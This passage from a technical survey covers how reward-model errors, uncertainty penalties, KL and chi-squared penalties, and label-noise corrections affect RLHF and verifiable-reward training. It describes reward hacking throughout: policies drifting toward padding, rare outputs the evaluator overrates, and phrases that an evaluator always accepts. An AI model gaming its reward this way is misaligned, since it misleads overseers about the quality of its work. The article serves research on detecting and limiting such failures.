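There were early reasons to doubt this approach. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found only a weak link between a reward model's estimated uncertainty and its actual errors. One possible explanation is Eisenstein and colleagues' later finding that models with the same pretraining share many errors. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), reward models trained in the same way on the same data disagreed about the same responses because of limited data and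 randomness in training, and this kind of disagreement measures noise error. Uncertainty estimates also vary with how developers build them. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares the common methods and finds that the model's size and initialization matter most.

Research on world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action, suggests that the link between disagreement and prediction error weakens away from familiar data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the rank correlation between the two was 0.678 in situations like those in training, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 one step ahead and about 0.20 at 11 to 15 steps ahead. In *Biased Dreams* (2026), Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues found that their model's long predictions drifted back toward familiar states, so disagreement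 shrank while the error stayed high, and the model sometimes predicted too much reward. That drift didn't recur in *Nothing to Disagree About*, where disagreement kept growing with the horizon. These results come from world models rather than reward models, but policy training also moves a reward model's inputs away from the data it learned from.

#### Discounting rewards in a grid world

Singha tested the assumption in a small grid world. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a goal and lost 0.1 points per step. It also earned 4 points for entering a trap, which the true objective penalized. Five value estimators learned from the observed reward, and three simulated annotators rated it. The method divided an action's estimated value by

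$$1 + \lambda\,(0.5\,\sigma_m + 0.5\,\sigma_h)$$

where σ₍m₎ is the standard deviation among the estimators, σ₍h₎ is the standard deviation among the annotators, and λ was 2. After 500 episodes on a 6 × 6 grid, trap visits per episode differed widely between versions of the method:

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Measures both uncertainties but doesn't discount | 13.5 |
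| Discounts by annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts by estimator disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounts by both | 0 |

Discounting clearly worked, but the design of the annotators made the test easy. The appendix gives the third annotator's ratings a standard deviation of 1.0 in traps and 0.2 everywhere else. The main text describes a different set of three, in which one annotator consistently finds the traps attractive and another rates them erratically. In both descriptions, the annotators disagree more in the traps because Singha designed them to. The experiment therefore shows what an agent can do when uncertainty is higher in misspecified states, but it doesn't show that real uncertainty is higher there.

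On a 10 × 10 grid, discounting cut trap visits over the last 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274, but the agent probably still missed the goal often, since its mean observed reward was only 1.23 and the goal alone was worth 10. Three conservative learning methods, which penalize unfamiliar actions or restrict policy updates, visited the traps at least as often as ordinary learning did. By then the traps were familiar, so caution about unfamiliar actions gave no protection. Singha acknowledges that if human feedback is consistently discriminatory, the method will preserve the bias while becoming robust to inconsistency in the feedback.

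#### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured uncertainty without an ensemble. They trained a small network to predict the activations in one layer of a reward model, using a language model's answers to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The network's prediction error is low on typical answers and high on unusual ones. Their "caution" method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward.

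They used this score to choose among up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B, with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. An answer key supplied the true reward. Each cell of the table gives the highest percentage of correct choices at any *n*, followed by the percentage at *n* = 512.

| Test questions | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
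| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

This is better evidence of transfer than the grid world, because nobody planted the errors or the uncertainty. The reward model ranked one long, wrong answer near the top of 1,000, and the penalty dropped it to 996th. A short, correct answer rose from 976th to first. An ensemble could have missed the long answer if all its members scored long answers highly, but caution detects unfamiliar answers without relying on disagreement between models.

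On the harder questions in MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty alone beat the combined score. The reward model was therefore most useful when the selection method ignored its score and picked the most typical answer. Pessimism limited the damage on these benchmarks but did not make the reward more informative.

The uncertainty measure also affected accuracy. At one of the best penalty weights, accuracy on GSM8K at *n* = 512 was 81.0% with caution, compared with 74.9% when the small network learned to predict the outputs of a random network. Larger predictors matched the reward model's activations more closely but led to worse answers being selected, apparently because they matched the activations too well on unusual answers. Low prediction error is therefore a poor guide to whether the penalty will work, and developers need some true rewards to test it.

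Caution would do little to penalize response B if B were typical. When a policy already pads most of its answers, the small network learns to predict padded answers accurately, so Caution doesn't penalize the reward model's bias toward padding. It might even penalize an unusually concise answer.

### What the KL penalty limits

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out a limit of the KL penalty. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, the proxy reward alone determines which one the optimal policy favors. The penalty can keep the policy from producing a bad output almost every time, but it can't make the policy prefer the better of two equally likely outputs.

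The distance the policy moves from the reference also doesn't determine the result. Developers sometimes reset the reference policy to the current policy during training. With *k* stages separated by resets, the factors exp(*r̂*/β) multiply, so the optimal policy is the same as in a single stage with a penalty of β/*k*. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the two procedures reached similar proxy rewards, as this predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The formula for the optimum can't explain that difference, so the path training takes must matter too.

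### Inference-time pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how much quality anyone can guarantee with an imperfect reward model. They measure its error by ε², the average squared error over the reference policy's responses. They also need the reference policy to produce good responses often enough to find them, which they express as coverage:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

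If the reference policy answers correctly 5% of the time, a policy that keeps only those answers, in the same proportions, has *C* = 20. A larger *C* means worse coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that any method will, in some cases, fall short of a comparison policy with coverage *C* by at least a quarter of √(*C*ε²). More sampling can't overcome this limit.

In best-of-*n*, drawing more responses raises the chance of getting a good one, but also the chance of getting a rare one with a huge reward error. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score. Best-of-10 picks it about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63%. In the bound for best-of-*n*, one term shrinks as *C*/*n* while another grows as √(*n*ε²), so developers have to choose an *n* that balances the two without seeing the true reward.

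Inference-time pessimism separates the amount of sampling from the strength of optimization. It replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which equals (*C*(π) − 1)/2 in Huang and colleagues' version. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \kappa}{\beta}\right\}$$

where κ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The method samples from this policy without any training:

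1. Draw *n* responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the κ for which the weights, max{0, (*r̂* − κ)/β}, average 1 over these responses.
3. Draw new responses one at a time. Accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
4. Return the first accepted response, or one extra draw if none of the *n* new responses passes.

Under the chi-squared penalty, weights grow linearly with the score, whereas under the KL penalty they grow exponentially. In the earlier example, 1% of reference answers are padded and the proxy scores them 2 points higher. Reducing β from 1 to 0.25 raises the padded share from 7% to 97% with the KL penalty, but only from 3% to 9% with the chi-squared penalty. β measures different things under the two penalties, so equal values don't mean equal strictness. However, the chi-squared penalty would need a β of about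 0.02 to reach 97%.

The limit on error doesn't depend on where the error comes from. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the policy's average error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,|\hat r - r^*|\,\big] \le \sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If the padded answers don't deserve their 2 extra points, ε² is 0.04. The bound is then 0.26 points when 9% of answers are padded and 1.94 points when 97% are. Noise and misspecification count equally in ε². But the guarantee depends on the evaluator's accuracy on ordinary responses, and a bias that affects many of them makes ε² large from the start.

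For normally distributed rewards, the expected shift in quality under a KL penalty was a covariance divided by β. With the chi-squared penalty, the same result holds for scores of any shape, provided that β is at least the gap between the average and lowest scores. No weight then hits zero, and each weight is 1 + (*r̂* − E₍ref₎[*r̂*])/β. Multiplying by true quality and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[q] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(q,\hat r)}{\beta}$$

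If the covariance is negative, staying closer to the reference makes the fall in quality smaller but never turns it into a gain.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) likewise uses a chi-squared penalty to guarantee an improvement in the unknown true reward, in tasks where an agent takes many actions. The guarantee requires the proxy and the true reward to be correlated under the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the right penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is that correlation, so a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. To set the penalty this way, developers have to know ρ, and they need some true rewards to estimate it.

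Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-*n* on GSM8K, using the language model Phi-3-Mini and *n* = 8,192. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy.

| Reward model | Best-of-*n* | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
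| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The method prevented a loss with the worst reward model and made little difference with the better ones. These results use the best β for each case, which developers wouldn't know in advance. Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses equally, including good ones.

### Why a small KL divergence can hide a large error

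Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. They construct a policy that is almost identical to the reference policy but produces responses with errors above a very high threshold *t* just often enough to raise the average proxy reward by a fixed amount.

Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³. Each row of the table describes a policy that raises the average proxy reward by at least 10 points.

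| Threshold *t* | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | KL divergence | log *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 16.1 |

The KL divergence falls toward zero as the threshold rises, so the penalty for the change becomes very small. Nearly all responses are the same as before, and true quality stays at about the reference level. With a lighter tail, such as a chance of e^(−*t*), this no longer works. Raising the probability of errors above 1,000 to 1 in 100 would then produce a KL divergence of about 9.9, and a higher threshold wouldn't reduce it.

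Coverage responds in the opposite way, as the last column shows. It squares the ratio of new to old probability, so it rises sharply when an extremely rare response becomes even slightly common. The logarithm of *C* is the Rényi divergence of order 2, one of a family of distances that includes the KL divergence as a limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting a Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails where a KL limit can fail. The paper tests this with artificial heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that searched for token sequences the reward model overrated. In both cases, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than the KL penalty did.

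To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and with Starling-7B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama-7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for sequences that Starling overrated. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

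These tests suggest that the extreme failure is unlikely for those two models, though they covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. The tests also don't show that a KL penalty is enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses have any error. Selecting the highest scores then brings quality back to average. They suspect that a similar link between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell even though typical reward models seem to have light tails.

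Developers can rule out infinite rewards by capping the score, and pass/fail verifiers do this automatically. But a cap can introduce its own misspecification. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous. A cap also doesn't prevent ordinary hacking. The models rewarded for writing "python" collapsed even though their scores were bounded.

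### Noise, misspecification and manipulation under pessimism

An uncertainty penalty suits noise that differs between evaluators, such as the effects of random seeds. It doesn't detect random labeling mistakes that all the evaluators learned from, and it also penalizes some good responses that are merely hard to score. Limiting distance from the reference policy reduces the harm from both types of noise, because it doesn't rely on disagreement between evaluators.

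An uncertainty penalty helps against misspecification only where the evaluators are uncertain about the cases they systematically misjudge. This seems to be true of unusual math answers, and it was true of the grid world by design. Elsewhere the penalty can increase the error while hiding it. Moving from A to B lowers the visible disagreement from 0.8 to 0.1, while the error in the mean score rises from 0 to 0.7. A policy penalized for disagreement for long enough should drift toward whatever all the evaluators overrate, so low disagreement at the end of training is weak evidence that the reward is right. Limiting the policy's distance from the reference policy is safer. This caps the damage from a systematic error, provided that the evaluator scores ordinary responses fairly well, but it leaves the error in place for any later training that lets the policy move further.

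Whether staying close to the reference policy prevents evaluator manipulation depends mostly on how often that policy already uses the trick. A policy that always uses a one-in-a-billion token sequence has a KL divergence of log 10⁹, or about 20.7, from the reference policy. If 5% of reference responses already contain a phrase that the evaluator always accepts, a policy that always uses the phrase has a divergence of only log 20, or about 3.0. A policy that gives only correct answers has the same divergence if 5% of reference responses are correct, so a penalty on distance alone cannot block the phrase and still allow the improvement. An uncertainty penalty can block the phrase if the evaluators disagree about it, but not if they all accept it.

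## Relabeling data and correcting for label noise

Averaging, uncertainty penalties and distance limits leave the training labels unchanged, but developers can also try to correct for errors in the labels. They can reverse or drop comparisons that look wrong, adjust the training loss for how often labelers make mistakes, or adjust the rewards from a verifier that makes mistakes. Adjusting the loss or the rewards requires an estimate of the error rate. Reversing or dropping labels requires a guess about which ones are wrong, usually based on whether a label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. This check can miss a bias that most raters share, because the bias is part of that pattern.

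### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Suppose labelers sometimes click the wrong button, so that a share ε of the recorded choices is the reverse of what they meant. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a loss that cancels such slips on average. They built it for direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The ordinary DPO loss for a pair in which *y*₍w₎ beat *y*₍l₎ is

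$$\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

It is small when training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The robust version subtracts some of the loss for the opposite order:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_\varepsilon(y_w, y_l) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

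With ε = 0.2, the recorded order gets a weight of 1.33 and the opposite order a weight of −0.33. This works because the effect of wrong labels cancels on average. If *L* is the loss under the order the labeler meant and *L*′ is the loss under the reverse, the formula gives [(1 − ε)*L* − ε*L*′]/(1 − 2ε) when the label is right, which has probability 1 − ε, and [(1 − ε)*L*′ − ε*L*]/(1 − 2ε) when it is wrong, which has probability ε. In the average the *L*′ terms cancel, leaving *L* × [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which is *L*. The same formula works for the loss of an ordinary reward model.

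The proof assumes that ε is the same for every pair, whatever the prompt and answers contain. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that the robust loss also needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as training on clean labels would, which is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

They tested the loss by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 pairs that each had a 40% chance of a reversed label. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO averaged a reward of 0.88 and the robust loss averaged 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. But the same classifier produced the original labels and the final grades, so the test contained no systematic bias for the correction to restore.

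Developers rarely know ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, but developers can infer little about it from the labels. If the longer answer wins 56% of comparisons, labelers may have preferred it 56% of the time with no labels flipped, 60% with 20% flipped, or 75% with 38% flipped. Guessing too high exaggerates every preference. If the real flip rate is 20% and developers assume 30%, an 80% preference is estimated as 95%. A 90% preference is estimated as 110%, which is impossible. The loss for that pair then has no minimum, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers' scores.

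### The correction restores the bias as well

The "clean" labels in this proof are free of random errors, but they may still differ from the true reward. Suppose raters prefer the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and random errors then flip 20% of the labels. The longer answer wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the recorded comparisons. A perfect correction restores the 60% rate, which raises the length bias from 0.24 to 0.41 in log-odds, the scale reward models use.

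The correction has the same effect on valid preferences. If raters prefer the better of two equally long answers 80% of the time, the slips reduce this to 68%, and the correction raises the log-odds from 0.75 to 1.39. The table also includes label smoothing, an older remedy that adds the loss for the opposite order instead of subtracting it. Smoothing trains the model to be less confident in every label.

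| Raters' preference | No slips | 20% slips, ordinary loss | 20% slips, label smoothing | 20% slips, robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer of two equally good answers (60%) | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Better of two equally long answers (80%) | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.39 |

Label smoothing weakens both the bias and the valid preference, while the robust loss strengthens both. Here the robust loss strengthens the valid preference slightly more, because slips compress strong preferences more than weak ones. A stronger bias would be strengthened more than the valid preference. If raters preferred longer answers 90% of the time, the robust loss would more than double the bias, from 1.05 to 2.20.

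With enough data, random labeling errors shrink all the gaps between scores but leave the answers in the same order. Best-of-*n* would therefore normally pick the same answer with or without the correction. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found a similar pattern in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* when they reversed labels in four public datasets. With 30% of labels reversed, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best test accuracy, but the probabilities they predicted moved toward 50%.

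The size of the gaps matters in KL-penalized training, where shrinking them has the same effect as raising β. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 2.6 without the correction and by 5.1 with it. The multiplier for the better answer rises far more, from 20 to 256, so the correction is worthwhile in this example. It does harm where the bias outweighs the difference in quality. For example, raters might prefer a short answer to a longer, worse one 55% of the time if length made no difference. With the length bias, the longer answer's reward is higher by 0.12 before the correction and by 0.20 after it.

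### Flipping and filtering suspect labels

A different approach looks for the wrong labels one by one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, gave an influential early version:

1. Train ten reward models on the same comparisons, each in a different random order.
2. For every comparison, subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score in each model, and average the ten differences. This average is the preference strength.
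3. Reverse the labels with the lowest strength, and soften those with a strength near zero.

Filtering works the same way except that developers drop the suspect comparisons instead of reversing them.

About 25% of the comparisons in Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset had a negative strength, meaning the ten models on average preferred the answer the labeler had rejected. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 16% of the 500 comparisons with the lowest strength, 54% of those with a strength near zero, and 96% of the 500 with the highest. Reward models trained only on the lowest-strength labels did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing those labels improved their accuracy.

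These results from January 2024 suggest that many of the reversed labels were mistakes. But GPT-4 was the main check on the labels, and it may favor long or well-formatted answers, as the reward models do. Where it does, its agreement with the reward models is poor evidence that a label was wrong.

In the length example, suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of equally good answers in which one is longer. They mean to choose the longer answer in 600 pairs and the shorter one in 400, but they slip in 20% of each group, so they choose the longer answer 560 times and the shorter one 440 times. A reward model that fits these labels scores the longer answer 0.24 higher in every pair, so all 440 choices of the shorter answer have a negative strength, though only 120 of them are slips. Reversing all 440 fixes those 120 but also reverses 320 choices that raters meant to make. It leaves the 80 slips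 that favored the longer answer, because they match the model's prediction.

The relabeling turns a 60% preference for the longer answer into a unanimous one. Training ten models instead of one doesn't prevent this, because all ten learn the same preference from the same labels. A new reward model will fit the relabeled data almost perfectly, and its copies will agree with one another, so the usual signs of label noise are gone even though the bias is far stronger than before.

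Reversing fewer labels does less damage. Suppose the dataset also contains 1,000 pairs of equally long answers, in which the better one wins 680 times. The 320 labels against the better answer have a strength of −0.75, so they rank lowest. The lowest fifth of all 2,000 labels then contains these 320 and only 80 of the labels that favor shorter answers. Reversing that fifth raises the share of comparisons that the longer answer wins from 56% to 64%, which is still more than raters intended.

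More recent filters compare similar examples instead of having reward models vote. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single flip rate doesn't fit preference data, because raters make more mistakes on complex or ambiguous prompts. Its method converts each prompt and answer into a vector and tries to match each recorded score with the model's prediction for a nearby example. Developers choose what share of the data must be matched, and training ignores the labels that fit their neighbors worst.

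Pan and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's error on the data the filter keeps. The bound includes a term for wrong labels that remain after filtering, and filtering shrinks this term only if wrong labels tend to be the inconsistent ones. Random mistakes usually are inconsistent, but a shared preference for length is consistent from one example to the next, so the filter would keep labels that reflect it and drop some that go against it.

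Pan and colleagues also ran Cleanlab, an automatic tool for finding suspect labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and 48% in SHP, a collection of human preferences between Reddit posts. If raters had made mistakes on 48% of SHP, its labels would be little better than random, so Cleanlab was probably also flagging labels that were not mistakes.

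### Disagreement that isn't noise

People often disagree about answers because they want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which three to five people judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In one pair, the prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person.

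Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, and unclear prompts in about a fifth. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref disputes and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Some raters may have missed these errors or taken them less seriously than others did.

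Developers routinely discard information about rater disagreement. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and many teams reduce several raters' choices to a majority vote. In an experiment on MultiPref, a reward model trained on majority votes gave the response it scored higher an average 66% chance of being preferred on pairs that most raters had called a tie. Training on every rater's label lowered this to 58%. Both models still predicted nearly as strong a preference on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

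Keeping only the pairs on which raters agree can greatly strengthen a bias. Suppose five raters judge pairs of equally good answers, and each independently picks the longer one with probability 60%. All five pick the longer answer in 7.8% of pairs and the shorter one in 1.0%, so the longer answer wins 88% of the unanimous pairs. The log-odds increase fivefold, from 0.41 to 2.03, because the odds for each rater multiply. A majority vote strengthens the bias less, raising the longer answer's win rate from 60% to 68%.

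Whether the 60% preference is an error depends on what the designers want. If length adds nothing for anyone, the preference is a bias, and filtering makes it worse. If 60% of users really like longer answers, the other 40% aren't making a mistake, and a policy trained on filtered labels won't reflect their preference. Zhang and colleagues instead trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, and these models were better than standard ones at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones. Keeping the disagreement lets developers see that they still have to decide whose preference should count.

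### Correcting a verifier's rewards

A verifier's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) can differ, so a single flip rate can't fully describe its errors. Random errors shrink the reward signal by the factor *J* = 1 − FPR − FNR. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two corrections for this.

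Backward correction replaces the observed reward *r̃* with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FPR}}{1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}}$$

If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, an accepted response gets a corrected reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. Correct responses then average 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But dividing by *J* also increases the random variation in the rewards, which makes them very noisy when *J* is small.

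Forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It weights the policy updates so that their average direction matches the one a perfect verifier would give. One way to do this is to weight accepted responses by FNR and rejected ones by FNR − 1. With the same error rates, these weights are 0.1 and −0.9. Correct responses then have an average weight of zero, and wrong ones have an average weight of −0.7, which is −*J*. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong responses, which raises the probability of correct ones.

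Developers can estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejects. Cai and colleagues report that both corrections beat uncorrected training and that forward correction was more stable when errors were common. Gupta and Joshi report that in one test, where the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, training scored 31.2 with forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gain over rule-based rewards was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

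The correction helped in the format test even though the errors there depended on content, which violated its assumption. However, the errors were all false negatives, which mostly slow learning even when they are systematic. A method that strengthens the remaining signal can partly offset that slowdown.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) applied backward correction to GRPO, the training method that uses group-relative advantages. They first set aside 20% of the training problems and damaged half of the correct solutions, for example by changing numbers in math answers. They ran a reward model on this set to estimate the model's two error rates, then trained on the remaining problems with corrected rewards.

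Correcting the rewards isn't enough, because group-relative advantages stay the same when all the rewards are shifted or rescaled. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replaced the standard deviation in the advantage formula with an estimate of what it would be without errors. In one setup, accuracy on GSM8K was 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with corrected rewards alone and 79.1% with both changes. In a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B, from 52.5% to 59.2%, with a reward model that accepted 2% of wrong solutions and rejected 39% of correct ones. On programming problems, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

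In this variant, subtracting FPR from every reward has no effect because training also subtracts the group mean, so the correction only divides the advantages by *J*. This is equivalent to lowering the KL penalty from β to *J*β and taking larger steps. The correction offsets the weaker signal, but it does not identify which responses the verifier misjudged, so it strengthens selection for everything the verifier rewards.

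The correction also doesn't recover all the accuracy lost to errors. When El Mansouri and colleagues added random errors with *J* = 0.3, Qwen3-4B scored 24.9% on a harder math benchmark without correction, 31.6% with it and 52.2% with perfect rewards. In another test, training with the correction scored about 5 points higher than training with perfect rewards. Removing the effect of errors can't explain that result, and they suggest that the correction also acts as regularization.

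### When the errors follow the content

Wrong answer keys are a harder test for these methods because each error is tied to a particular question. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) started with a dataset in which earlier researchers had used Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers marked wrong as labels. Some of those answers were right, but the original key listed only one of several valid answers or the checker failed to recognize an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data using GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a GPT-5 judge and manual checks. Part of the robustness to noise reported in earlier studies came from these correct labels.

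They then trained the same model with wrong answer keys on half of the questions, and gave forward correction the true error rates. It didn't help consistently, and neither did four other changes to GRPO intended to make training more robust. All five methods ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean data.

Knowing the average error rates isn't enough to correct the reward on every question. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. If the answer key contains that wrong answer, the verifier rejects every correct response and accepts 57% of the wrong ones, so *J* is −0.57 for this question. If half of the questions are like this and the rest have correct keys, the average FNR is 50%, the average FPR is 29%, and *J* is 0.21 overall. A correction based on these averages makes the same adjustment everywhere,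 so it can't reverse the reward on the questions where it favors wrong answers.

The source of the wrong answers also matters. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label can influence training only if the policy sometimes produces a response that matches it. If the label is the model's most common wrong answer, the model is often rewarded for that mistake. When all the labels were wrong in this way, Zhu and Kang's model earned 149% more reward on average than it did with correct labels, and its responses became less varied. They call this a confirmation bias loop. Using random numbers as labels also did harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started.

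Zhu and Kang found similar problems with real annotation errors. They checked 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372. Across five models, training on the corrected tasks gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the originals. Using forward correction on the originals still gave accuracy 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than training on the corrected tasks, and for one model it did significantly worse than no forward correction.

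Methods that detect wrong labels also struggle when the errors depend on the content being labeled. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME on simulated robots that learn to walk or run from comparisons between short clips of movement. RIME trusts labels that agree with the current reward model and reverses those that strongly disagree. The study concentrated the errors on certain pairs of clips, such as those that looked alike or that the reward model scored almost equally, instead of reversing labels uniformly at random.

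RIME often lost to at least one of three methods that don't try to detect wrong labels. A method as good as its three rivals would come first in 25% of comparisons. RIME came first in 37% and 44% of the comparisons on two walking tasks, but in only 6% on a running task.

RIME's performance depended heavily on the type of label error. With 30% of labels wrong on the running task, its average score was 473 when the errors were uniform and 182 when they fell on the pairs that the reward model could barely tell apart. Li and colleagues also designed errors to get past RIME by reversing labels where the wrong choice best matched the reward model's prediction. At 40% wrong labels, these errors cut the score from 309 to 26. On one of the walking tasks, however, both of these error types did less harm than uniform errors.

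Errors that depend on content can be fairly harmless. When a small vision-language model judged images of a pole balancing on a cart, it got 46% of the comparisons wrong, yet the system learned much more than it did with uniform errors at the same rate. Most of the mistakes involved nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. Relabeling seems riskier. SURF, one of the three rival methods, used its own reward model to label extra pairs and often came last. Li and colleagues suggest that this amplified the original errors.

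### What cleaner labels do for each source of error

Correcting for noise is a good idea when mistakes are random and developers can measure their rate. The corrections then recover some or all of the lost signal but add variance. They add little complexity, and lowering β or collecting more labels can achieve part of the same effect. If the mistakes depend on the question or the answer, it is better to gather new evidence about the doubtful labels, as Zhu and Kang did by checking database queries by hand. That new evidence also needs to be checked for errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a small verifier that reconsiders only rejected answers and adds 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy. It can restore correct answers that were wrongly rejected, but it can also accept wrong ones, and its false positive rate is unreported.

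None of these methods removes misspecification. The loss corrections restore a bias to its strength in the raters' intended choices, and relabeling by a model or filtering by consensus can make it much stronger. Developers can test for this by counting how often the longer answer wins before and after they clean the data. In the example with 20% slips, removing noise should raise the longer answer's win rate from 56% to 60%. If it reaches 80%, the cleaning has also strengthened the preference for longer answers. The same test works for headings, flattery or any other feature that developers suspect, but it can't detect biases they haven't thought to check.

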